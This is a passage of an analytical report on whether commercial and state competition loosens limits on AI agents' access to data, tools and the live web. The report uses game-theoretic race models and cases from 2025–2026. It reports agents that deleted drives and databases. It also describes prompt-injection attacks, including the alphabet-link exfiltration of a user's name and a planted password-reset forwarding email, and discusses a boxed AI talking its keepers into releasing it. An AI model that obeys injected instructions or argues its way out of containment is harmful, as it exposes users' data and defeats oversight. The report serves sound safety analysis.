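# Whether competition erodes the limits on AI agents' access to data and live information

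## What limits on an agent's access are in question, and who can loosen them?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a code runner or links to other apps. For example, an agent might open a mailbox, find an email, write a reply and send it, whereas a chatbot would only suggest what to write. Access limits are rules or barriers on what an agent can read, reach or change. Most of them make the agent less useful, so a company that sells agents has a commercial reason to relax them. The worry is that competition between companies, and between states, will loosen the limits faster than anyone can make the agents safe. Judging whether this is happening requires separating the different kinds of access that these limits cover.

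### One agent, with the limits coming off

Suppose a user asks an agent to sort her email and book a trip to a conference in Lisbon. Without any access, the agent can explain how to set up mail folders and describe Lisbon in general terms. If she lets it read her inbox, it can find the conference dates in the organiser's invitation. It can also read everything else in her inbox, which may include doctor's appointments, private conversations and financial information (Tom's Guide, *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot before letting it loose*).

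The agent can search a stored copy of the web to find out which airlines flew to Lisbon when the copy was made. With live internet access, it can look up today's fares. With its own browser, it can fill in the airline's booking form. If it can also use a saved payment card, and nobody requires it to ask first, it can buy the ticket, tell the organiser when its user lands, and delete any mail it judges is no longer needed. Misreading the dates would then cost her several hundred euros, whereas with only the stored copy it would have led to a bad suggestion.

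Products close to this already exist. OpenAI announced its personal agents, "dots", in September 2026. The company says they can schedule meetings and make travel arrangements, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. Each dot has its own computer and works across the apps its user connects (OpenAI, *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots*, 2026). The catalogue has more than 4,000 apps, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking*.

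### Four kinds of limit

**Which data the agent can read.** Private data usually reaches an agent through a connector, a link that lets it read or act in another service such as email, files or a calendar. A connector tends to open more than the task needs. For example, an agent asked to sort this week's mail may get access to ten years of it. Disconnecting the service doesn't fully undo the access. Search Engine Journal reports that a dot gets nothing new from a disconnected app but keeps what it has already saved to memory, and that users can't view or edit those individual memories.

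**Whether its information is live or stored.** A language model learns from text collected up to a certain date, the training cutoff, and training gives it no information about anything later. A search tool can supply newer information without retraining. The model writes a query, and ordinary software runs it and adds the results to the text the model is working from. The model can then use a page written this morning, even if its training ended months ago. Without search, or recent information from a user or an inbox, the Lisbon agent would be guessing at fares from an earlier year's data.

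An agent can search an offline web, a stored collection of pages, without contacting real sites. For example, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, by default searches an index of web pages that OpenAI maintains instead of fetching the live pages, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. The stored pages go out of date, and an agent can't use them for tasks such as booking a seat. However, OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* explains that no live request leaves OpenAI's network, so an attacker can't collect data through one.

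One limit is the sandbox, an isolated computing environment that restricts which files, networks and programs an agent can use. By default, OpenAI's Codex running on a user's own machine can write only to the folder it is working in and has no network access. In the cloud version, a setup phase may use the network to install software and may hold passwords and keys. OpenAI's system removes those secrets before the agent starts, and the agent works offline unless the user allows network access.

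**Which actions need approval.** OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes four settings, from strictest to loosest. ChatGPT can ask before every read and every change, read freely and ask before changes, approve low-risk actions on its own, or perform all supported actions without asking. The general menu offers only the first three, and a user can choose the fourth, "allow all", only for an individual app or account. OpenAI's examples of actions that may need extra review include sending an email, deleting a file and buying something. Auto-approve is a setting that lets the agent act without asking the user to confirm each step.

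OpenAI treats the sandbox and the approval rule as separate layers, which is a useful distinction. A sealed sandbox with nothing valuable in it leaves an agent little harm to do, even if the agent never asks permission. Without such a sandbox, an agent can still wreck a computer after asking about everything, if its user clicks "yes" without reading. But a single setting can change several limits at once, as with a Codex option that OpenAI nicknamed "yolo" and advises against. It removes the sandbox and the approvals, and switches web search from the stored index to live pages.

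### Prompt injection

Much of the danger in giving an agent wide access arises because a language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text, and can't reliably tell which parts to obey. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in a web page or an email, and the agent that reads the text follows them. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Simon Willison (2025), the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", warned against combining private data, exposure to untrusted text, and some way to send data out in one agent. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft, because the agent then has no private data to steal, no exposure to the attacker's instructions, or no way to send the data out.

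An email assistant has all three more or less by design. Anyone can write to the inbox, the inbox receives password resets, and the assistant can forward mail. Willison gives the example of a friendly note asking the assistant to forward the user's password-reset emails to the attacker and then delete them.

It is hard to list every way an agent can send data out, because even opening a web page tells the page's owner which page was opened. Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, describes a July 2026 attack that relied on this. Anthropic had built Claude's page-reading tool so that it could not open an address that an attacker had told Claude to compose, but it could follow links on pages it had already read. A researcher, Ayush Paul, set up a site with a page for every letter of the alphabet and a notice telling AI assistants to spell out their user's name by following the links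 to those pages. Claude complied, and Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following such links.

OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* describes a blunter remedy, an optional setting that restricts browsing to stored pages, switches off agent mode and blocks several other routes by which data could leave. OpenAI acknowledges that injected instructions can still arrive in a stored page or an uploaded file and distort an answer. Willison approved of the design but inferred that if some users need Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT's ordinary settings do not robustly protect anyone against a determined thief. That inference seems logically right, and OpenAI's position is that most people don't face such an adversary.

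Blocking an agent from sending data out does not prevent accidental harm. An agent can delete the wrong folder with no attacker involved and no outside connection.

### Where the limits apply, and who sets them

The same model can work under very different limits in training, in testing, in the developer's internal use and in the released product. In training, the model attempts tasks repeatedly and the developer reinforces what succeeds. The developer alone decides whether those attempts touch real websites, and no customer is there to approve a step or complain. In testing, evaluators may deliberately set dangerous tasks, such as breaking into a computer system, to find out what the model can do, so a hole in the sandbox matters more than it would during ordinary office work. A change in one setting is weak evidence about the others. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic both cut off live internet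 access in training or testing during 2026, while consumer agents were gaining more of it.

*Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the company's rules for its own staff. Their agents may search only the stored web. The agents can reach expected network destinations, need approval for unfamiliar ones, and are blocked from some, such as the text-sharing site Pastebin. Employees can't override these requirements. A private user of the ChatGPT desktop app can turn on "full access", which, according to OpenAI's *Permission modes*, lets the agent edit any file on the computer and run commands with network access, all without approval. OpenAI warns that this significantly increases the risk of data loss and leaks. The contrast is less damning because OpenAI sells other employers the same means of restricting their staff, but the company plainly considers tighter limits workable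 for its own engineers.

Five parties can set limits on a released agent:

- The developer decides which tools exist, what the defaults are and which restrictions nobody else can lift.
- The user connects accounts and chooses when the agent must ask.
- An employer can withhold an app from its staff or allow it only to certain roles.
- The data owner, such as a mail provider or a website, decides what to hand over.
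- The law can forbid a use of personal data that every setting permits.

An action goes through only if every layer of permission allows it. OpenAI notes, for example, that a user's saved approval doesn't override restrictions set by her employer or mail provider. A developer under pressure from rivals can therefore remove its own limits but not an employer's. Users can't loosen some of the developer's limits either. When a dot looks for useful updates that nobody has requested, it can read connected sources and take private notes, but its research tools can't send messages or operate a browser, and the user's own rules can't change that.

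The developer can always set the default, the setting that applies unless someone changes it. At launch, business customers on the Enterprise plan got dots as a trial version that was off by default. By 2 December 2026 dots were on by default for those customers, according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*. If an administrator had never changed the setting, the company went from having no dots to having them available.

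Security engineers have an old rule called least privilege, which is to give a program only the access its task requires. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a consensus document with more than 100 contributors, put it first among ten principles for managing the risks of agents. They also found that responsibility for those risks is spread across developers, the organisations that deploy agents, cloud providers and open-source projects, and that no single actor can guarantee safety.

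### When wider access counts as erosion

In this report, erosion means that access widens without enough safeguards, or enough evidence of reliability, to keep the risk from rising. People often confuse wider access with weaker protection, but an agent can gain a great deal of access without erosion if protection improves enough to match.

In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on most plans of Claude Code, its coding agent. The agent no longer stops for the user to approve each step, and an automatic check blocks actions that it classes as dangerous. The change removes the user's approval as a limit, but the automatic check may stop more harmful commands. Willison reports that Anthropic ran a test with 1,053 paid developers in which it swapped one permission request per session for a clearly harmful command. Only 13.6% of the developers refused it, while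 Anthropic calculated that auto mode would have blocked 89% of those commands.

On those figures, the change widens agents' access without eroding the limits on it, at least per command. The improvement is roughly eightfold, so the gain would disappear if developers responded by leaving agents to run unattended and the agents encountered eight times as many dangerous commands. Paid testers may also approve commands more freely than people protecting their own files.

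The evidence on prompt injection is harder to weigh. Anthropic commissioned an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to attack the system in 72 scenarios, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's newest models. This is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4% (dividing three by the number of trials gives a rough upper bound), or higher if attempts within a scenario tend to fail together. Real attackers can also try other scenarios. Willison would like to believe the result but asked for more independent confirmation. He suggested an attack that he thought no version of auto mode could stop, in which a project's instructions include installing a malicious package as a routine step before running tests.

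### Earlier proposals to confine an AI

The idea of limiting what an AI can reach is much older than commercial agents, but its early proponents were worried about a different danger, a machine far cleverer than people with goals of its own. The science-fiction writer and computer scientist Vernor Vinge argued in 1993 that confinement would fail against such a machine. He compared it to a person locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over the years, he supposed, the prisoner would come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set him free.

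The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the options in *Superintelligence* (2014). John Danaher's summary of the chapter for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies distinguishes two forms of "boxing". Physical boxing shuts the machine in a container and removes the devices through which it could act. Informational boxing restricts what flows in and out, in the extreme case to typed questions and yes-or-no answers. "Stunting" means handicapping the system with slow hardware, little memory or a narrow range of data, such as only facts about peptide chemistry. Bostrom doubted all of these options. A clever enough system might persuade its keepers to loosen the limits, or infer a good deal about the world from data its makers thought narrow, and a system stunted enough to be safe might not be intelligent enough to be worth building.

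Today's limits resemble these proposals fairly closely. A sandbox is a box, and an offline web is a partial form of informational containment. Today's limits also make an AI less useful. In Danaher's account, Bostrom observed that physical containment has this effect and that some sponsors and developers may be unwilling to accept it.

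## Why would competition loosen these limits?

Limits make an AI less useful, so a developer might dislike them even with no competitors. Competition adds another reason to loosen them. If one company's agent asks before every purchase and another's doesn't, impatient customers can move to the second company. The cautious company then loses business without making those customers any safer. People who worry about competition think this leads to a race to the bottom, in which each company loosens its limits because others do, and all end up worse off than if all had kept them.

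### A game with two developers

Numbers make the argument easier to check. Take two developers who share a market worth 10, each of whom can restrict its agent's access or open it up. If both restrict, each earns 5. If only one opens, it earns 8 and its rival earns 2, because customers prefer the agent that does more. If both open, neither has an advantage and they split the market evenly again. Opening also costs whoever does it an expected loss, L, from lawsuits, refunds and customers who leave after an accident. (An expected loss is the size of a loss times its probability, so a 1% chance of losing 100 counts as 1.)

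| One developer's earnings | If its rival restricts | If its rival opens |
|---|---|---|
| It restricts | 5 | 2 |
| It opens | 8 − L | 5 − L |

If the rival restricts access, a developer does better by opening when 8 − L is more than 5. If the rival opens access, the developer does better by opening when 5 − L is more than 2. Both conditions hold exactly when L is below 3. Each developer then does better by opening, whatever it expects the other to do, and both end up with 5 − L.

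If L is 1, for example, developers that both loosen the limits earn 4 each, although they would have earned 5 each by keeping them. Neither gains by going back to restricting alone, since its earnings would drop from 4 to 2. A promise to restrict doesn't help much either, because a developer that breaks it while the other keeps it earns 7. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If L is above 3, restricting is better whatever the rival does, and competition does no damage.

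L counts only the losses that fall on the developer. Suppose opening causes a total expected harm of 10, and the developer bears a fraction f of it. Then L is 10f, and the developer benefits from opening if 10f is less than the 3 it gains in business, so if f is below 0.3. A developer that bears a fifth of the harm loses 2 and gains 3, so it opens. When both developers do this, they cause a total expected harm of 20, of which 16 falls on other people, while competing for a market that is still worth 10. A developer that bore the whole harm would never open, because it would lose 10 to gain 3.

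For agents, f could be low. If an agent leaks a mailbox, this harms the user and the people who wrote to her, who never agreed to the risk. An accident might also hurt the rival developer by putting customers off agents in general, but this doesn't restrain the developer that causes the accident, because the rival's losses aren't part of that developer's L.

This result depends mostly on the assumption that opening only moves customers from one developer to the other, so the market is worth 10 in every cell of the table. If the table also included benefits to users, the outcome in which both developers open could be the better one.

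The game describes access limits only if customers notice the limits and switch developers because of them. That seems plausible for approval prompts, which often interrupt people, but much less plausible for limits on internet access during training, which customers never see. A developer would gain from loosening those only if the wider access gave it a better or cheaper model. The game also requires that wider access still does harm after the developer has added its safeguards. If the safeguards bring the total harm close to zero, the wider access doesn't count as erosion.

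A low f can be a problem even without a rival. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists both race dynamics and corporate indifference, where companies accept known risks for profit, among the factors that make AI risks worse. In the current game, a monopolist has no reason to open because there are no rival's customers to take. If opening also brought in new customers, a monopolist would be similarly tempted, and competition would only partly explain why companies open.

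### *Racing to the Precipice*

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race between any number of teams to build the first very powerful AI. Their model is about safety precautions in general, of which access limits are one kind. It has these variables:

- n is the number of teams.
- c is a team's capability at building AI, which the model picks at random for each team, anywhere between 0 and a maximum, µ.
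- s is the level of precautions that a team chooses, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete safety).
- e is the enmity between teams, from 0 (a team doesn't mind who builds the AI) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

Each team's score is its skill minus its safety precautions, c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. When µ is large, skill mostly decides the race and skimping on safety gains little, but when µ is close to 0, skimping is nearly the only way to win, and teams take no precautions.

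Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own. They suggested that teams in a real race might reach it gradually, each cutting its precautions slightly in response to the others until none wants to cut further.

The simplest case is the one in which no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, when research groups knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If a team trims its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than losing, because the AI succeeds with probability s and a success is worth e more to the winner than to the others. On the other side, the team might have won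 anyway, with probability 1/n, and its AI is now more likely to fail by ε. That costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

s = µ / (e × n)

and if this comes to 1 or more, teams take full precautions. With µ at 2 and e at 1, two teams are completely safe. Five teams choose an s of 0.4, which means a 60% chance of disaster. Halving the enmity between those five would bring the risk down to 20%.

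Knowing more makes things worse than this. When each team knows its own capability and nobody else's, the weak teams gamble, as they have little chance otherwise. When everyone's capability is public, what matters is the leader's margin over the runner-up. If the leader takes too many precautions, the runner-up can profitably overtake it by taking very few. The leader can afford a safety level equal to its margin divided by e, so with e at 1 and a margin of 0.1 it runs a 90% risk of disaster, however brilliant it is. Working through the formulas in the paper, again with µ at 2 and e at 1, gives these chances of disaster:

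| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams generally mean more danger, except when capability is private and µ is high. In that case, only unusually weak teams take risks, and the winner is less likely to be one of them when more teams compete. With µ at 5 and e at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1.3%. Public knowledge is sometimes safer than private knowledge when µ and e are both low, which reverses the order of the last two rows. Having no knowledge is always safest.

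These results depend on some strong assumptions. The model subtracts every unit of precaution from a team's score, and precautions have no benefit except a lower chance of disaster. A commenter on LessWrong's *AI arms race* page doubted this, arguing that a team may need some kinds of safety for its AI to be effective in the real world. If so, the more careful team could sometimes also be faster. The commenter also proposed adding a government regulator, which the model lacks. The model also has only one race with one winner, so a team can't come second and still sell a decent product.

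Every team in the model suffers the disaster in full and still cuts corners, because when enmity is high, losing the race is almost as bad for it as the disaster. The result therefore doesn't depend on harm falling on outsiders. Making developers pay for all the harm they cause, which solves the two-developer game, wouldn't stop the corner-cutting here.

The model of a race with a single prize seems to fit the market for consumer agents poorly, because several companies sell agents at once and a company that is a few months behind still has customers. It would fit better if developers, or states, believed that the first to reach some capability would keep a lasting lead. Even then, competition would give a developer a reason to loosen an access limit only if the limit noticeably slowed its team, which it wouldn't if the developer's models learned as well from an offline web as from the real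 one.

The finding about information concerns what teams know about each other's capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues left uncertainty about other teams' safety levels to future versions of the model, so the finding isn't an argument against developers publishing their access limits. If anything, it is a reason to worry about public leaderboards, which show each company how close its rivals are.

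### Tools, agents and the people who supervise them

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed in the early 2010s that people could avoid much of the danger from AI by building "tool" AI. A tool finds the best action and leaves a person to carry it out, as Google Maps does when it shows a driver a route. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents would outcompete tools, both for economic reasons and because agents would be more intelligent.

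The economic pressure to auto-approve an agent's actions grows as agents improve, even if no rival does anything new, because human approval takes up a larger share of the total time. If a human overseer accounts for half the time a trading program takes to reach a decision, improving the program can never more than double the overall speed. Similarly, if an agent needs nine minutes for a task and its user spends one minute on approvals, removing the approvals saves 10% of the time. Once a better model does the same work in one minute, approvals take up half the time, and removing them doubles the speed.

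Gwern also expected the overseers to become less useful. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of programs, strong human players at first chose most of the moves. By around 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square, so keeping a person in charge had started to lose games.

The argument about intelligence bears more directly on access to data. An agent can decide what to look up, which examples to learn from and how long to spend on a question, and it can use databases and the internet. Gwern gave a short proof that this can only help. An agent can always choose to only answer, so it can match any tool, and it can do better whenever some other action is useful. Gwern acknowledged that the proof assumes the agent has learned when not to act.

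The proof has a gap when applied to access limits, because of prompt injection. An agent can't reliably ignore an attacker's instructions, so a tool its user never needed can still do harm. An email assistant that can't forward mail may therefore be a better product than one that can, at least for some users.

Much of Gwern's case is also about usefulness, which would matter even without rivals, since a monopolist's customers would find approvals tedious too. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, similarly explains developers' interest in agents by saying that agents make business sense and users want them. The competition in Gwern's argument is mostly among users, since a firm or an army that uses agents can outcompete one that uses tools. Gwern granted that regulation and fear of rare disasters might slow or stop the adoption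 of agents, but thought the pressure to adopt them would always be there.

The strength of the pressure must depend on the limit. Approvals slow down almost every task. A stored copy of the web may be good enough for a report on medieval trade but useless for booking a seat.

### Adoption races

OpenAI made a similar point about users in its 2023 white paper *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*. It warned of "adoption races", in which competing firms or governments adopt agents without properly checking that they are reliable. This is tempting because an agent can succeed on average while failing in rare but important cases, which a firm in a hurry can miss or ignore.

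The white paper's example is a coding agent that writes software very quickly but occasionally leaves a serious security flaw. A company that thinks its competitor is using the agent without human supervision may feel it has to do the same or lose business. Soon every firm's software is open to attack, although each firm would have preferred to go slower. This is the two-developer game again, but with the developers' customers as the players. It can happen even if the agent's developer keeps sensible defaults, as long as customers can turn the supervision off.

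OpenAI also described how competition could weaken protection without changing what an agent can access. A company can use a second AI model to monitor the agent. If the monitor is as large as the agent and reads everything the agent writes, it may double the cost of running the service, and a monitor that reasons at length costs even more. Companies competing on price might therefore cut the monitoring. The agent's permissions would stay the same, so anyone who tracked only those would miss the change.

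The coding example is hypothetical, so it shows how a race could happen but isn't evidence that one has. It applies to access limits only if firms gain most of their speed by removing them, and firms might gain nearly as much by letting an agent run unattended inside a good sandbox. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* recommends sandboxes and strong network controls, but OpenAI already doubted then that existing sandboxes would contain highly capable agents. If that doubt is right, firms that think a sandbox lets them move fast safely may be wrong.

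### Selection among agents

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that selection can loosen these limits even if no company reasons like a player in a game. Natural selection requires a population that varies, traits that carry over from one generation to the next, and differences in how well the variants spread. Hendrycks thought that AI systems would meet all three conditions. Developers release many versions and copy what worked into the next ones, and companies and armies adopt the versions they find more useful. If the versions that act with less supervision spread faster, they come to dominate, even if nobody intended to remove supervision.

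A small advantage is enough for less restricted agents to take over most use, if it lasts. Suppose two kinds of agent start out equally popular, and use of the less restricted kind grows 10% more each month than use of the other. After two years, the less restricted kind has about 91% of all use.

Hendrycks was especially worried that selection would favour agents that deceive people and gain power for themselves. Access limits are a simpler matter because most of them are settings outside the model. A developer can restore an approval step with a software update more easily than it can remove a tendency to deceive. But better-behaved models wouldn't relieve the pressure on the companies that set the limits. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes a related distinction between competitive deployment and misaligned AI, treating them as separate routes to catastrophe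 that may need different safeguards.

Selection will loosen access limits only if people choose agents partly for their access. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer, may be an example. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that people had adopted it rapidly since its release in November 2025. Such agents can have access to a user's files and online services. But OpenClaw was also new and fashionable, and anyone could modify it, so its growth doesn't show that wide access was the attraction.

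Selection can also favour limits. A user whose agent deletes her photographs will probably stop using it and tell her friends. But selection works badly against harm that appears late or affects someone else. If the agent leaks a colleague's home address, the user may never find out and so keep recommending it.

### Getting used to unsafe access

The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term "normalization of deviance" for how an organisation comes to accept departures from its own rules as normal. The standard example is the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Data had shown erosion in colder temperatures, but people kept explaining the warnings away because earlier flights had returned safely. The security researcher Johann Rehberger applied the idea to AI in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, an essay on his blog Embrace The Red.

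Rehberger argues that a language model's output is never fully trustworthy, so the systems around the model have to check it before anything important happens. He thinks companies increasingly let it trigger consequential actions unchecked. Because this usually goes well, in his account, they lower their guard or drop human oversight altogether. They take a series of shortcuts that everyone regards as temporary, and eventually people forget why the precaution was there. He pointed out that agents had already formatted hard drives and wiped a production database.

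The mistake is easy to make. If an agent with wide access does serious damage once in every 1,000 tasks on average, someone who gives it 200 tasks has about an 82% chance of seeing no damage, and could reasonably feel that the approvals had been a waste of time. A clean record is even weaker evidence about attacks, because attackers can wait until agents are common enough, and have access to enough, to be worth attacking. When Willison wrote about the essay in December 2025, he had been worrying that nobody would care about prompt injection without a headline-grabbing case of it causing real economic harm.

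In Rehberger's account, competition speeds up the drift, as do hype and the wish to cut costs. A company with no rivals could get careless in the same way, so carelessness alone doesn't show that companies are racing.

The argument applies only when the people relaxing an access limit are relying on the absence of accidents. Anthropic measured how human approvals compared with its automatic check, and although the comparison had weaknesses, it gave the company a reason for dropping the approvals that didn't depend on luck. A company's response to a near miss is probably the best way to tell whether it has drifted or is following the evidence. If it has drifted, it will explain the near miss away, but if it is following the evidence, it will tighten something even if a competitor doesn't.

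### How worried are experts?

Many AI risk researchers take competition very seriously. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks. The survey ran in three rounds from September to November 2025 and used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own.

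One of the 24 risks was "competitive dynamics", meaning that AI developers or states race for economic or strategic advantage, which makes them more likely to release unsafe systems. If companies and governments carried on as usual, the experts gave it an average severity of 3.49 out of 5, which put it level with two other risks, "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks", at the top of the list. They put the chance of it causing a catastrophe within five years, meaning something like a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, at 16.6% (95% confidence interval 12.0% to 21.6%). If companies and governments made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, the estimate fell to 7%, one of the largest drops in the study. This might mean the experts think racing is fairly tractable, though Saeri and colleagues caution that a risk that starts high has further to fall.

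Saeri and colleagues give much the same explanation of the danger as the two-developer game. A developer that slows down for safety loses business, while most of the benefit goes to society at large.

These numbers are better evidence of what specialists believe than of what will happen. Each expert rated only the risks in their own field, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. Some experts volunteered for the survey, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. Specialists also tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than forecasters with good track records do. When all the experts picked the three risks that concerned them most, competitive dynamics wasn't among the five most common choices.

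The study's definition of competitive dynamics already includes the claim that racing makes unsafe releases more likely, so the ratings can't test that claim. The definition also covers hurried development and use of every kind of AI, which makes the ratings hard to use as evidence about agents. A company in a hurry might skip its safety tests but leave its agents' access limits unchanged, and an expert who feared that would have given the same high rating as one who feared looser limits.

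## Why might competition leave the limits in place or strengthen them?

Companies compete on safety as well as convenience, so competition can give a developer a reason to keep a limit. If a bank refuses to buy any agent that might leak its files, the developer with the best-isolated agent gets the contract. A separate argument is that developers will loosen the limits but that this need not do harm, because wider access is useful and safeguards improve alongside it. Either argument could be right even if the other is wrong. Customers might avoid careless developers so consistently that access barely widens, or they might ignore safety while better safeguards still keep the risk down.

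### Customers who prefer restraint

In the two-developer game, if only one developer opened its agent's access, it took 3 from its rival because customers preferred the agent that did more. If it instead takes x, it earns 5 + x − L, where L is its expected loss from accidents, and its rival earns 5 − x. Whatever the rival does, opening access earns more than restricting it only if x is greater than L.

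Customers can therefore protect the limits in two ways. They can sue or demand refunds after accidents, which raises L, and some can refuse to buy agents with wide access, which lowers x. If opening access drives away more customers than it attracts, x is negative, and the developer does better by restricting access even when accidents cost it nothing.

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then at OpenAI, set out the standard economic account of when competition encourages safety. Customers who know how safe a product is, and care, will avoid a dangerous one or pay less for it. The company that sells it also loses reputation and risks lawsuits and new regulation. Drug companies, like AI companies, benefit from getting to market early. The researchers argue that they don't race to the bottom on safety because regulation, liability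 and market forces in established industries make a company bear more of the cost of its own failures.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a similar argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They agreed that races to the bottom are common, citing American garment factories, meatpacking, steamboats, mining and early aviation. They argued that these races happened because companies could pass the costs of poor safety on to others, and ended once regulation stopped that. They expected market forces alone to prevent such races in many uses of AI, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be worth buying. They wanted regulation where market forces fall short.

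### Self-driving cars

Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence from AI itself is a comparison of four companies developing self-driving cars. Waymo, which reportedly deployed its cars cautiously, had the best safety record and led the market. Cruise was more aggressive and had worse safety results. It lost its licence and was due to shut down in 2025. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. Tesla was facing lawsuits, and critics often accused it of using its customers as testers. Narayanan and Kapoor thought that safety had caused much of this difference in success.

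The comparison has held up only partly. Noema's *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* still credits Waymo with the best safety results so far, and reports that in June 2026, after malfunctions, the company recalled the software on all its vehicles and suspended highway driving. In doing so, a market leader tightened a limit on its own product. But Tesla now operates robotaxis in several parts of Texas, so an aggressive approach hasn't kept it out of the market.

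Four companies are also a small sample, and better engineering could have made Waymo both safer and more successful. More importantly, Cruise fell behind largely because a regulator took away its licence. Narayanan and Kapoor describe regulation's role as "small but helpful", but in Cruise's case it looks decisive, and an email agent generally needs no licence that a regulator could take away. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* draws the opposite lesson from the same industry, that companies will cut corners to reach the market quickly unless they face sufficient regulation and clear standards.

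### What business buyers have asked for

Some advisers to corporate buyers want much tighter limits. In late 2025 the advisory firm Gartner told companies to block all AI browsers "in the foreseeable future", as quoted in TechNewsWorld's *Gartner Recommends Avoiding AI Browsers*. These browsers, such as Perplexity's Comet and OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, have a built-in agent. Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use* lists reasons including prompt injection, expensive mistaken purchases, and employees telling the browser to complete their cybersecurity training.

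If companies follow Gartner's advice to ban AI browsers, a developer that ships a loosely restricted browser loses business customers. However, Gartner also complained that the default settings put user experience ahead of security, apparently because developers had decided that convenience would sell. Security Boulevard's *Gartner's AI Browser Ban* (2025) called the ban futile because the tools had already spread throughout companies. If employees use the browsers regardless, their employers' objections put little pressure on the developer.

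A dispute over data retention in 2026 is better evidence, because a developer changed its policy. Retention concerns what the developer keeps of the material an agent handles, not what the agent can read. Under "zero data retention", the developer keeps neither the customer's prompts nor the model's responses after processing a request. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June, it stopped offering this for the new model and required business customers to let it hold their data for 30 days. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that the company made the change because an attacker can spread an attack over many sessions and accounts, and software that checks each request separately and then discards it will miss the pattern.

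Microsoft limited its employees' use of the model within days, according to Reuters' *Microsoft limits employee use of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026), which cited The Verge. But the security chiefs of two other buyers, Databricks and Stripe, endorsed the policy on Anthropic's help page. Anthropic still wrote in August that the policy posed "real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

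OpenAI didn't follow. On 19 August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed a system that looks for suspicious patterns across many requests. The data stays on the customer's infrastructure, or in OpenAI's storage under encryption keys that only the customer holds, and OpenAI's staff see the type of alert but not the content. About two weeks later, Anthropic announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, developed with more than 100 customers. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, took Anthropic's reversal as a sign that business customers were beginning to influence how developers design their safeguards.

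Business customers can clearly get a developer to change its policy quickly. The effect on safety is harder to judge, because the retained data was a safeguard against misuse. Anthropic let eligible customers use the models with zero retention until the new system was ready. It temporarily gave up data it had called essential for detecting attacks that span multiple requests, although its real-time checks still applied to those customers. In late November, Anthropic's *Covered Models* still described this as a temporary option during a phased rollout, with 30 days' retention as the default for everyone else. The buyers were protecting their own secrets, and whether people outside those companies remain as safe depends on how well the new system works.

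Consumers have had less influence. Axios reports that OpenAI's zero-retention controls don't cover its free plan or paid consumer plans. According to Business Standard, OpenAI doesn't train on business customers' data by default, but people on personal plans have to opt out. The executives who spoke up about retention in 2026, including Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, were asking for certainty on behalf of businesses. Large companies can also pay for advice. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026), for example, gave the firm's clients guidance on discussing Anthropic's release with their boards.

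### Wider access that is worth having

The original two-developer game fixed the market at 10, so wider access couldn't create value. Suppose instead that when both developers open access, agents become useful enough to attract new customers, and each developer earns an extra g.

| One developer's earnings | If its rival restricts | If its rival opens |
|---|---|---|
| It restricts | 5 | 2 |
| It opens | 8 − L | 5 + g − L |

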